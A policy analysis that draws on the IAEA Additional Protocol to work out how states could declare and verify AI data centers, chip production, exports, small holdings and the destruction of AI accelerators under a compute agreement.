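A nuclear site can be as small as one room. For example, a hospital that uses depleted uranium as shielding in a radiotherapy unit could declare only the room that houses it. A state could likewise declare only the rooms with AI accelerators in a shared data center, but inspectors would then have no total for the building to compare with its electricity use. The company that runs the building may not be able to help much, because companies that lease space to many customers often have little idea how much power individual racks use, according to Vercellino and colleagues.

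A better rule would have the operator declare the whole building, its power supply and its tenants, and have each tenant report its chips to the government. Small tenants should not be able to avoid reporting by each staying below a threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prevents this by counting all chips in the same place as one cluster.

Under the Protocol's rules, Hall C would still count as part of the site if it were leased to a foreign company, because ownership does not matter. The lease would not prove that the tenant was hosting websites, and the hall's 8 MW could run more than 5,000 H100s, so inspectors would want to look inside.

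### One system on several campuses

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart. They do not have to be on the same network. This is a sensible rule for a database, but it could count halls that train a single model together as separate data centers.

The boundary of the Abilene campus would be hard to define. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft is working with the developer Crusoe on an adjacent 900 MW site, and that another developer, Vantage, is building a campus for OpenAI's Stargate project just across the county line. A boundary based on distance would group Microsoft's buildings with OpenAI's, while one based on who can use the chips might exclude Microsoft's buildings and include the Vantage campus.

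The Protocol allows a site to consist of separate areas, but inspectors may go anywhere on a site, and few states would accept that for a "site" hundreds of kilometers across. It would be simpler to declare each campus separately and list, in the entry for its network building, every campus it connects to. The entries for connected campuses would have to match. The right to ask about related places, as in Article 2.b.(ii), would need to apply at any distance. The article sets no limit, although the places in the guidelines' example are all within 8 km of a site.

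The network equipment may also show that a campus is part of a larger cluster. Meta's 150 MW site is part of a planned 1 GW cluster. Ardestani and colleagues explain that Meta gave each chip twice the network bandwidth of Nvidia's reference design because it expected the site to join that cluster. If Ruritania declared a campus with a similar network but no outside links, inspectors could ask why it had paid for the extra bandwidth.

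### Classified halls

The Protocol has no general exemption for secret buildings on a site. Ruritania's one-line entry for its site security building gives the building's size and notes that visits will need managed access. An entry for a hall used for classified AI projects could similarly give its size and power supply but not the nature of the work.

This might be enough if the agreement only capped the number of chips. A hall with 20 MW for computing equipment could run about 14,000 to 17,000 H100s, and the verifier could assume the higher number without going inside. The estimate depends on the chip model, so the state would at least have to let someone confirm which one is installed.

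An agreement that limited training would need much more, because neither the building's size nor its electricity use would show what the chips had computed. The state would have to accept some monitoring inside the hall. If it could refuse by calling the work classified, it could exempt any hall it wanted.

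## Lists of equipment: manufacturing, exports and AI hardware

Uranium enrichment plants and AI data centers both depend on equipment that few companies can make. Annex I of the Additional Protocol lists nuclear-related manufacturing activities that a state must declare every year, and Annex II lists equipment and materials whose export it must report every quarter. A similar pair of lists for AI would cover chip factories and chip shipments, and analysts could compare both with the importing state's chip inventory.

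### What a state declares about its workshops

Annex I of the IAEA's model text has fifteen entries, which fall into three groups.

| Purpose | What the workshop makes |
|---|---|
| Enriching uranium (seven entries) | Centrifuges or their rotor tubes; diffusion barriers; laser systems; electromagnetic separators; columns for chemical enrichment; nozzles or vortex tubes that separate isotopes in fast-moving gas; uranium plasma generators |
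| Running reactors (four) | Zirconium tubes; heavy water; very pure graphite; control rods |
| Handling and reprocessing spent fuel (four) | Transport and storage flasks; tanks shaped to prevent a chain reaction; fuel-chopping machines; hot cells |

For each location, the state describes the "scale of operations". According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the negotiators never discussed what this phrase meant and agreed only that the figures did not have to be precise. The IAEA's guidelines suggest giving the location's approximate capacity and how much of it was used, or just the output. The state does not have to declare a factory that could make listed items but makes none.

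Even rough figures can give the IAEA reason to ask questions. Ruritania first declares a heavy-water plant with a capacity of 200 tonnes a year, running at about half of that. In the next update, the capacity is 300 tonnes and the plant is running at 70 percent, so its output has roughly doubled. Ruritania explains that it will stockpile some of the heavy water for export. If no export reports followed, the IAEA could ask where the heavy water had gone.

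### Exports, and imports on request

Annex II is 42 pages long. For each export of a listed item, the state reports the item's identity and quantity, the date, and the intended place of use in the receiving state. Under the guidelines, a state that exported nothing in a quarter still submits a form marked "Nothing to declare".

The importing state has to confirm an export only if the IAEA asks. The negotiators agreed on this rule after a long argument. China pointed out that an export licence does not prove that anything was shipped, and wanted reports of actual exports and imports. Germany, Egypt, Spain and Switzerland wanted no import reports. The European Community had already suggested a compromise in 1992, under which the exporter would report and the IAEA could check with the importer. It did so partly because many countries did not license imports of such equipment.

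Austria argued that the IAEA also needed to know what happened to an item after it arrived, but the compromise does not provide for that. An importer confirms a delivery once and does not have to report later moves under this article, such as to another building, unless the equipment leaves the country.

The importer can also answer "not received". In either case, under the guidelines, the reply should be specific enough to support a request to visit the place.

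Ruritania's specimen reports show, perhaps by accident, how the IAEA can check the two lists against each other. In June 2001 the Ruritanian company United Carbon exported 34 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite that it had produced itself, and in November it exported another 21 tonnes. But the manufacturing declaration names only one graphite producer, Specialty Metals. United Carbon may have stopped production before the date of that declaration, but the IAEA would have good reason to ask whether it had.

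### Design intent and numerical limits

Annex II defines most equipment by what it is for. It covers pressure vessels and fuel-loading machines "especially designed or prepared" for a reactor, but not a steel vessel made for a chemical plant, even if it looks much the same.

Other entries set numerical thresholds. Graphite is on the list if its impurities absorb no more neutrons than 5 parts per million of boron would, its density is above 1.50 grams per cubic centimeter, and more than 30 tonnes go to one country within 12 months. Ruritania had to report the November shipment of 21 tonnes, which was below the threshold by itself, because the same country had received 34 tonnes in June.

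In January 1997 Belgium proposed limiting all export reports to items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear uses. The US preferred technical parameters, objecting that Belgium's test was subjective because it depended on the exporting country's motives or beliefs. An inspector can measure density but not intent, though numerical limits are easier to evade deliberately. For example, a buyer could order 29 tonnes of graphite from each of three countries, and none of the three countries would have to report it.

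Some entries require judgement even when they include numerical specifications. A note to the graphite entry in Annex II lets the exporting government decide whether the graphite is for a reactor. Annex I has no such note, because the negotiators left out the words "for nuclear reactor use" after a dispute. Australia said it understood the omission to mean that states would declare graphite and heavy-water production for every purpose. Germany replied that not being very explicit about details was sometimes helpful when seeking consensus.

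### How the lists became shorter

The IAEA's Secretariat first proposed in early 1992 that states with comprehensive agreements report their stocks, production, exports and imports of sensitive equipment. Canada opposed reporting production, the US opposed reporting both production and stocks, and Japan opposed the whole proposal. By May, the Secretariat had dropped stocks and production. It proposed reporting on manufacturing again in 1995, and in its 1996 draft it asked for the annual output and capacity of workshops that made, assembled or maintained sixteen kinds of item.

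The table summarises the arguments over what the committee then removed, from the account by Rosenthal and colleagues.

| Removed | For keeping it | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Production figures | US: a large gap between capacity and output might be a sign of undeclared work | Brazil: states should be able to withhold sensitive figures. Germany: rough estimates would reveal the same gap |
| Maintenance | Secretariat: a state that uses such equipment has to maintain it, even if it bought it abroad | Argentina, Egypt, Germany and Spain asked for its removal; the committee concluded that states doing only maintenance, at places not otherwise declared, would be rare or non-existent |
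| Tritium | Australia and others: a competent beginner could use it to boost a fission bomb | Japan: it is for hydrogen bombs, which require an atomic bomb first |
| Beryllium | Austria and others: it indicates manufacturing skill and can help a research reactor produce strategic materials | Japan, the US and others: other materials, including water, can do the same job in a reactor |

The Secretariat also argued for keeping tritium, beryllium and boron-10 because they are signs of processes that can yield nuclear material, but it eventually agreed to leave them out. The chairman encouraged states to report them voluntarily, and Ruritania reports a few kilograms of beryllium.

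The US also wanted Annex I to include equipment for enriching other elements, since a state could adapt it for uranium. Germany replied that governments could not be expected to recognise every non-nuclear technology that someone might adapt. AI hardware has the same problem on a larger scale, because gaming cards and scientific supercomputers can also run AI models.

### Amending the lists

Article 16.b makes the annexes easy, in principle, to keep up to date. The IAEA's Board can amend either annex on the advice of a working group of experts that any member state may join. The change takes effect in every protocol four months later, without ratification by states.

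Several governments had disliked a duty that could grow without their consent. Egypt and Syria wanted each state to approve changes, while Spain and Mexico wanted a vote by the General Conference, which includes all member states. Germany warned that individual approval would be cumbersome and would leave states with different lists. Belgium, which was not always on the Board, suggested the working group as a compromise.

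By 2022 the IAEA Board had never set up a working group of experts to advise on amending the annexes, and both were still in their original form, according to Mayhew's *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) describes the one serious attempt to update them. In 2006 the Secretariat proposed a review to a committee considering how to strengthen safeguards. The Secretariat suggested, among other things, that states declare where they store listed equipment, because the IAEA had no routine way to find out what happened to parts from a dismantled plant. The committee could not agree on any recommendations. Rockwood and colleagues blame resistance led by Iran, which the IAEA had recently found in non-compliance, and distrust of the proposal's supporters after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

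Annex II was originally a copy of the export-control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, as it stood in October 1995. By November 2016, the group's list was in its thirteenth version. An exporter in one of these countries may therefore need one list for its licence and a much older one for the report to the IAEA.

Mayhew describes twelve technologies that the annexes cover poorly or not at all. One is equipment for making uranium tetrachloride, the feed material for electromagnetic separation. The lists were written in response to Iraq's programme, which used this method, yet they have a gap at one of the programme's main steps. Another is the electrorefiner, which some newer reprocessing methods use. The entry on reactor coolant pumps refers to a US engineering standard that has since changed. Nuclear-grade graphite has become so much easier to obtain that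 experts might decide to remove it from the lists.

Rockwood and colleagues thought an update to the lists unlikely in the near or medium term, and suggested a permanent working group with no deadline for reaching conclusions. A list of AI hardware that went 25 years without amendment would omit nearly every chip in use, so a permanent group for AI hardware would need a deadline, and probably the power to make technical changes itself unless a majority of states objected.

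### Lists for AI hardware

The following lists are an illustration and do not come from a published proposal.

| Item | What the manufacturer's state declares | What the exporter's state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Number finished, by model | Model, serial numbers and destination building |
| High-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that supply an accelerator with data | Gigabytes produced, by type | Gigabytes and the factory that will use them |
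| Switches and links fast enough to join accelerators into a cluster | Number produced, by speed | Number, speed and destination building |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon | Machines completed | Each machine and its destination factory |

Lithography reports would give the earliest warning, since a chip factory needs these machines long before it ships chips. They would also be the easiest to collect. The Dutch company ASML has so far been the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could report on almost the whole market.

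Inspectors could check a factory's declared chip production against the memory it received. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so a factory that received 8 million gigabytes would have enough for about 100,000 H100s. If it declared only 60,000 finished chips, the other 3.2 million gigabytes should be in its stores, in other products or recorded as scrap.

Rough production figures would be much less useful for accelerators than they are for centrifuges. The IAEA can accept an approximate number of rotor tubes because it measures the uranium precisely. In an AI agreement, inspectors would count the accelerators themselves, and an estimate within 20 percent would leave room to hide thousands of them. Chip companies would probably make the same objection as Brazil, so exact figures might have to go only to the inspecting agency.

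The exemption for unused capability would also be risky, because a factory that makes phone processors can often make accelerators with the same machines. It would be safer to list every factory that uses an advanced manufacturing process, whatever it currently produces.

Taiwan makes most of the world's leading accelerators, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. The IAEA still inspects nuclear facilities there. An AI agreement would need a similar arrangement, because without Taiwan's figures it would account for very little of the production of these chips.

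### How fast chip thresholds change

US export controls define AI chips mainly by performance, and their recent history shows how difficult it is to keep such a definition stable:

- In October 2022 the US restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links.
- A rule effective 17 November 2023 changed the parameters. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, it also required exporters to notify the government about certain chips just below the threshold, and exempted chips for consumer applications.
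- In January 2025 the US issued its AI Diffusion Rule, and exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. That same May the government announced that it would not enforce some of the new requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).
- From 15 January 2026 the US began to consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, having previously presumed that it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes the conditions, which include testing in the US.

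The Compute Law Blog gives the 2026 limits for this treatment as a "total processing performance" (speed multiplied by bit length) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets the first limit, with a score of 15,824.

The US therefore introduced new performance criteria twice in a little over three years. The first change closed a loophole that a manufacturer had found. The second reflected a decision to allow more sales to China, though the chips it covers still require a licence. An AI declaration would need updating when chip designs change, but not for most changes in trade policy. Mayhew points out that the Protocol's annexes are not a control list, so listing an item does not restrict trade in it.

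This makes it possible to set the threshold low and leave it there. If a declaration covered every chip above, say, a quarter of an H100's speed, new models would qualify automatically and nobody would gain much by designing a chip just below the threshold. A low threshold would also include many gaming cards, which millions of people buy one at a time. A rule modelled on the graphite entry could require states to report these cards only when more than a certain number went to one buyer within 12 months. The threshold would still need occasional revision, since a future chip might be slow by this measure but very good at running finished models.

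As a backup, an expert group could add a chip below the threshold to the list if the manufacturer had clearly designed it for AI data centers, with fast links and large memory. Judging design intent would be subjective, as the US complained in 1997, but a mistake would only mean some extra paperwork.

### Checking exports against an inventory

Suppose Ruritania makes no accelerators, imports H100s from several countries, and has no chips in transit when 2027 begins. At the end of that year, analysts compare the exporters' reports with Ruritania's chip inventory declaration.

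| | H100s |
|---|---|
| Ruritania's inventory on 1 January | 20,000 |
| Exports to Ruritania reported during the year | + 50,000 |
| Still in transit on 31 December | − 4,000 |
| Failed and scrapped | − 1,500 |
| Resold to Uratopia | − 2,500 |
| **Expected inventory on 31 December** | **62,000** |
| **Declared inventory** | **62,000** |

The account balances, but three of its lines depend at least partly on Ruritania's own statements. The chips in transit are the easiest to check, because their serial numbers should appear in the next inventory. Analysts could check the failed chips by asking for the manufacturer's records of returns or for the chips themselves. The resale is an export, so they could ask Uratopia to confirm it.

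Uratopia replies that it received 1,500 of the 2,500 chips and marks the other 1,000 H100s "not received". The shipment may be late, a customs office may have lost the paperwork, or Ruritania may never have sent the chips and may be running them in an undeclared building.

Under the Protocol's deadlines, the answer could come almost seven months after the supposed sale. If Ruritania dated the resale 1 October 2027, its export report would be due on 29 February 2028. Uratopia would then have until 29 April, 60 days later, to answer a request made that day. Long before then, 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

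Importers of AI chips should therefore confirm every delivery without waiting for a request, perhaps within two weeks. Processing the forms by hand would be a heavy burden for officials, but exporters and importers already keep electronic records, and software could match the serial numbers. The system would also have to avoid counting a chip more than once when it crosses several borders on its way from a chip factory to a server manufacturer and then to a data center.

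### Smuggling

Smugglers would not report their exports. Their activity would appear, if at all, as a shortfall in the country that first received the chips.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, some of them bound for China. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. An inspector who read only the labels might miss such chips, so an inventory should also record the identifiers stored in the chips' electronics.

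The US government considers diversion serious enough to restrict chip sales to five countries that are not under an arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule does not show how many chips have gone missing in these countries.

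An inventory in each of the five would help answer that question. But a government that was helping the smugglers could claim to have every chip that exporters had reported, so inspectors would also have to visit some of the buildings and count the chips.

### Computing that crosses a border without the chips

The same US rule deals with remote use of chips, a gap that better export reports could not close. A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting a data center in Malaysia and sending its code over the internet. Even if the exporter's report, Malaysia's confirmation and Malaysia's chip inventory were all accurate, they would not show that a Chinese company was using the chips.

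The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also applies if only the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule aims to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the January 2026 policy already requires exporters who want to use it to list any intended remote customers in certain countries, including China.

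Annex II has no equivalent, because nobody can enrich uranium in another country's centrifuges over the internet. The nearest thing in the Protocol is the duty to declare state-sponsored research "carried out anywhere". An AI agreement could add a quarterly report on computing services sold abroad, in which the data center's operator would give

- the building and the type of chip,
- the customer, its ultimate parent company and their countries,
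- the number of chip-hours the customer used.

The customer's government could then confirm the rental on request, as an importer confirms a delivery. But the government might not know about the rental, particularly if the customer had used a foreign subsidiary, so it would need to require its companies to report the computing power they rent abroad.

The agreement would also have to replace "significant" with a number, which would bring back the weakness of the graphite rule. A developer could rent a modest amount from each of ten providers and stay below the threshold at every one. To detect this, providers would have to report rentals well below the level of concern, so that the inspecting agency could total them for each customer. A developer could easily run thousands of copies of a finished model across ten data centers, although splitting one large training run among them would be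 slow and inconvenient.

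## Exempted material, waste and chips outside full accounting

The IAEA does not keep full accounts of uranium and thorium at an early stage of processing, material that it has exempted, or waste from which nuclear material cannot practicably be recovered. Articles 2.a.(vi) to (viii) of the Protocol still require a state to declare these stocks, in less detail. A chip inventory would have similar gaps. Some owners would have too few accelerators to be included, some would say that theirs were unrelated to AI, and others would report theirs as scrap.

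### Early-stage uranium and thorium

Full accounting begins once uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment. For earlier stages, INFCIRC/153, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, requires a state to report only certain imports and exports, excluding those for non-nuclear purposes. A government could therefore import uranium concentrate for a ceramics industry, store it and later use it in a secret enrichment programme without the IAEA ever learning that the stock existed.

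Under Article 2.a.(vi), a state lists every place that holds more than 10 tonnes of such uranium or 20 tonnes of such thorium, and gives the material's chemical form and use. The IAEA's guidelines provide codes for nuclear, non-nuclear and "not designated" uses. Ruritania uses the "not designated" code for a national stockpile of 1,000 tonnes.

The state also reports imports and exports for non-nuclear purposes above the same quantities. A state can't avoid this by splitting up a shipment. If Ruritania sends Smalitania 4.2, 3.2 and 4.9 tonnes of uranium in one year, it has to report all three shipments because they add up to more than 10 tonnes.

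A similar rule covers stocks that are too small to list individually. The state adds up the stocks at all other places that hold more than one tonne each, and reports the total if it exceeds 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium. Suppose five potteries hold 4, 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.8 tonnes of uranium. The state leaves out the fifth, which holds less than one tonne, and reports the other four's total of 11 tonnes. If the first pottery used up 2 tonnes, the total would fall to 9 tonnes and the state would report nothing.

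Inspectors may visit any location that a state identifies under this article, but the total does not identify any locations, so they would first have to ask where the material was.

Ruritania's thorium shows what else the rule can miss. On 1 October 2001 the country has 24 tonnes, all counted in the aggregate and intended for reactor fuel. Two weeks later it exports 25 tonnes for non-nuclear purposes. Its only thorium plant produces nothing more that year, yet on 31 December it still has 20 tonnes for reactor fuel. At least 21 tonnes of the export must therefore have come from somewhere else. If they came from places holding too little to be counted, there were at least 21 such places. The discrepancy may just be a slip in the guidelines, but the IAEA would want a real state to explain it.

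### Exempt material

A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small quantities. Paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153 limits what a whole country may have exempt at any one time:

- 1 kg of special fissionable material,
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium and depleted uranium containing more than 0.5 percent uranium-235,
- 20 tonnes of more depleted uranium,
- 20 tonnes of thorium.

The one-kilogram limit applies to a weighted total. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment, and less enriched uranium at its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. A state could therefore use its whole allowance on 1 kg of plutonium, 1.1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or 222 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 3 percent. Ruritania has 11 grams of plutonium, 35 grams of uranium enriched to 40 percent and 60 grams enriched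 to 2 percent. Together these count as about 25 grams, a fortieth of the allowance.

Paragraph 36 allows material to be exempted based on its use. It covers gram quantities in instrument sensors, plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, and recoverable material in non-nuclear products such as alloys and ceramics. It sets no maximum amount for the material in those products.

A kilogram of plutonium is too little for a bomb, but small exempt quantities can support secret research, as they did at Al Tuwaitha. An exemption by use could cover many tonnes. Under Article 2.a.(vii), the state has to declare where all its paragraph 37 material is and what it is for. It has to declare material in non-nuclear activities only if it exceeds the paragraph 37 limits and is not yet in its "non-nuclear end-use form".

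ABC Casting, a Ruritanian company that makes radiation shields, has 12.5 tonnes of depleted uranium in October 2001 and 10.5 tonnes at the end of the year. The company has presumably made the other two tonnes into shields, which Ruritania no longer has to declare. Once the company has used another half a tonne, Ruritania can stop declaring the rest too.

### Waste

Under paragraph 11 of INFCIRC/153, safeguards on nuclear material end when the IAEA determines that the material "has been consumed", has been diluted until it is useless for any relevant nuclear activity, or "has become practicably irrecoverable". If a state merely considers recovery impracticable or undesirable "for the time being", it must consult the IAEA about what safeguards to apply. The paragraph sets no numerical thresholds. *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards*, by IAEA staff members Fattah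 and Khlebnikov, suggests technical criteria for material that operators measure and discard.

A large stock of waste can contain a useful amount of plutonium even if each container has very little, and a state might later find a way to extract it. Article 2.a.(viii) therefore covers intermediate- and high-level waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 and is no longer under safeguards. The state reports each year on any of this waste it has moved, and gives 180 days' notice before processing it further. It need not give notice of repackaging the waste or setting it in glass, unless the work separates elements.

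In May 2002 Ruritania gives 212 days' notice that it will process a tank of liquid waste containing 180 grams of plutonium. Its stated purpose is to recover the plutonium and turn the remaining waste into glass. Whether material in waste is "irrecoverable" evidently depends on how much effort a state is willing to put into recovering it.

### A thousand small owners

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also exempts small quantities of chips, up to 16 H100-equivalents. Owners may not pool or network these chips, or move them between sites to evade monitoring. Governments must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice new clusters. Scher and colleagues do not expect many chips outside clusters to be unaccounted for once governments have counted the clusters.

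The total could still be large. A thousand owners with 16 H100-equivalents each would have 16,000 between them, worth about $500 million at 2025 prices. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on a similar number, up to 16,384 H100s. If someone combined the owners' chips into one cluster, it could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 18 hours.

Chips would be much less useful apart, but perhaps not useless. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that training methods that need less communication between chips make it easier to divide computing power into pieces too small for regulators to notice.

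The Protocol's aggregation rule would catch most of this. If a chip agreement kept the same proportions, a state would add up the holdings of all owners with more than 1.6 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the individual threshold, and report the total if it exceeded 16.

| Each of 1,000 owners has | Total | Reported under the 16-unit threshold alone? | Reported with an aggregate rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
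| 16 H100-equivalents | 16,000 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 8,000 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 | 1,500 | No | No |

A thousand owners would be able to keep at most about 1,600 H100-equivalents out of the declaration, down from 16,000. To keep 16,000 out, a state would need about 10,000 owners with little more than one H100 each.

Governments could estimate the total from sales records without visiting every owner. Article 2.a.(vi) likewise does not require "detailed nuclear material accountancy". But a chip agreement should not copy the article's omission of addresses. Each government could keep a list of owners and tell the inspecting agency how many there are in each region, so that inspectors could ask about a sudden increase. Governments should also count subsidiaries of one company as a single owner. Otherwise a company could avoid full accounting by dividing its chips among a thousand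 subsidiaries with 16 each.

### Accelerators for other work

Film studios use accelerators to render graphics, laboratories use them to simulate the climate or molecules, and banks use them to price investments. Some cryptocurrency miners use graphics cards that can also run AI models. These owners would probably ask for an exemption based on use, like the one for uranium in ceramics.

The Protocol lets a state stop declaring uranium in its non-nuclear end-use form because someone would have to undo a manufacturing process to recover it. An AI accelerator can change use without any such step. A laboratory can stop a climate simulation and start training a language model on the same chips within minutes. An owner can also change business, as CoreWeave did when it went from mining cryptocurrency to becoming a large provider of AI computing.

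Inspectors could not easily tell from outside that the use had changed. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power consumption alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and that nobody has published false-alarm rates for detecting training this way. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip utilization has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only for cooperating cloud operators. Researchers have not systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work.

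Even 95 percent accuracy could be too low for an inspector. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others, so more than four in five alarms would be false.

A few kinds of hardware might qualify as being in a non-AI end-use form:

- **Single-purpose mining chips.** Most bitcoin miners use chips that can do nothing else. These are not AI accelerators, so they would not need an exemption.
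- **Chips built into another product**, such as a car or a hospital scanner. Someone could remove them, but would have to take apart many products to get a useful number.
- **Accelerators with some circuits permanently disabled.** Many scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, while AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. An H100 that could perform only 64-bit operations would have about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed.

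For this reason, the draft by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors restrict the precision of a chip's arithmetic. A software setting would not be enough, because the owner could change it back. Hardware locks will not be ready soon. Ansari cites an estimate that a related technology, chips that meter their own use, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

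For now, it makes more sense to count every accelerator capable of AI work, whatever its current use. The draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes this approach, since its definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for something else if people can effectively repurpose it. The declared use would still be worth recording with a code like the IAEA's. Inspectors could visit a weather center less often than an AI company, and ask questions if the center started buying faster network equipment.

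### How long chips last

Accelerators usually go out of service because newer ones are better. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) reports that Google's cloud service shut down its last Nvidia P100s in September 2026 after nine years, and that Microsoft's cloud service retired the V100 after eight, although the chips still worked in both cases.

Companies write off the cost sooner. Amazon had cut the accounting life of its data-center equipment from six years to five, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet still used six, according to 李's June 2026 Chinese news report, *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*. Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the fact that old chips still work does not prove the accounting is right. Equally, a chip worth nothing in a company's accounts may still be able to train a model.

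Evidence on failures is harder to interpret, because operators count different things. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3. People often convert those caused by faulty chips and memory into a failure rate of 9 percent a year, but Zeoli points out that many such faults need only a restart. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. By contrast, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, where many cases needed repair by the supplier.

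An inventory must account for chips that operators permanently replace. Zeoli estimates that one US research cluster permanently replaces 0.36 percent of its Nvidia A100s and 0.82 percent of its H100s a year. The H100 figure corresponds to only two cards in 146 days, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

Ruritania's imaginary chip account for 2027 listed 1,500 H100s as failed and scrapped. Its average stock that year was about 41,000, so at an annual failure rate of 0.82 percent it should have lost about 340. The other 1,160 may reflect a bad batch or rough handling, or Ruritania may have moved working chips to an undeclared building. Inspectors could judge this better if every operator reported its replacements, because they could then compare Ruritania's losses with those elsewhere.

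### Stored, resold or shredded

Old accelerators can still be worth money. The broker Barkr calculates that quality-adjusted resale prices were 18 percent higher in March 2026 than in July 2024, reaching the highest level in its index. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* reports that the hourly price of renting an H100 rose from just under $2 in January 2026 to nearly $3 by the summer.

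Others doubt that the used market is so strong. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that buyers need power, cooling and expertise, so they are largely the same companies that sell the chips. It also expected H100s to become uneconomic in data centers short of power once Nvidia's next generation was widely available, but this year's rental prices do not support that so far. Kroll's *Valuing AI Servers* also finds that resale restrictions and rapid obsolescence limit the market.

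Inspectors should be sceptical of an operator that reports scrapping large numbers of working H100s. If there are few buyers, resales should be easier to trace.

The table compares what can happen to a retired chip with the nuclear rules. The last column is an illustration.

| What happens to the chip | Could it train a model again? | Closest nuclear case | When it leaves the owner's account |
|---|---|---|---|
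| The owner stores it | Yes, once reinstalled | Material in a store | It stays |
| The owner sells it abroad | Yes | Material sent to another state | When the buyer's government accepts responsibility |
| It breaks | Often, after repair | Waste that is not worth recovering "for the time being" | It stays |
| The owner strips it for parts | Perhaps, if the processor and its memory survive | Scrap containing recoverable material | When inspectors have accounted for the processor and memory |
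| The owner shreds it | No | "Practicably irrecoverable" material | When inspectors certify its destruction |

The IAEA's 1965 safeguards rules offer a model for chips in storage. A state could put source material in a sealed store and promise not to remove any without telling the IAEA first. In return, it had to send only two accounting reports a year and accept one inspection. A sealed room of old accelerators would be just as easy to check, although inspectors would want to visit more often if the chips were still fast enough to be valuable.

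Scher and colleagues' draft agreement treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working ones until the agreement's technical body has coordinated certification of their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, or salvage and resell the components without permission. These rules remove any advantage in calling a chip broken. They would also inconvenience honest operators, who would have to keep broken chips until inspectors arrived and give 14 days' notice before returning a faulty one to the manufacturer. A standing permission for returns would help, as long as the manufacturer confirmed each one.

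### Proof of destruction

The draft leaves the method of destruction to an annex that nobody has written. The main risk is substitution, in which an owner shreds worthless hardware and keeps the real chips. A procedure might look like this:

1. Inspectors match each chip's serial number and electronic identifier to the inventory. A dead chip may not respond electronically, so they open or X-ray a random sample to check that the processor is genuine.
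2. The operator seals the chips in containers and records everyone who handles them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes this kind of chain of custody for the supply of new chips.
3. The operator shreds the processor and its memory while inspectors watch in person or on camera. Cutting up the circuit board is not enough, because someone could move the processor to a new one.
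4. Inspectors weigh the fragments and issue a certificate that lists every serial number.

The sample can be fairly small. If 100 of Ruritania's 1,500 scrapped H100s were dummies and inspectors opened 50 at random, they would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one dummy.

Once destroyed, the chips would need less attention than nuclear waste. The IAEA continues to track waste that has left safeguards because it still contains plutonium. Nobody can recover a working processor from fragments, so a chip agreement would need no equivalent of Article 2.a.(viii) for destroyed chips.

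### Empty data centers

The IAEA's model text calls a nuclear facility "closed-down" once work has stopped and the nuclear material has been removed. It becomes "decommissioned" only when the operator has removed or disabled the structures and equipment essential for its use, so that the facility is not used to store nuclear material and can no longer be used to handle it. A closed-down facility still counts as a site, so the duty to describe its buildings and the inspectors' right of access continue.

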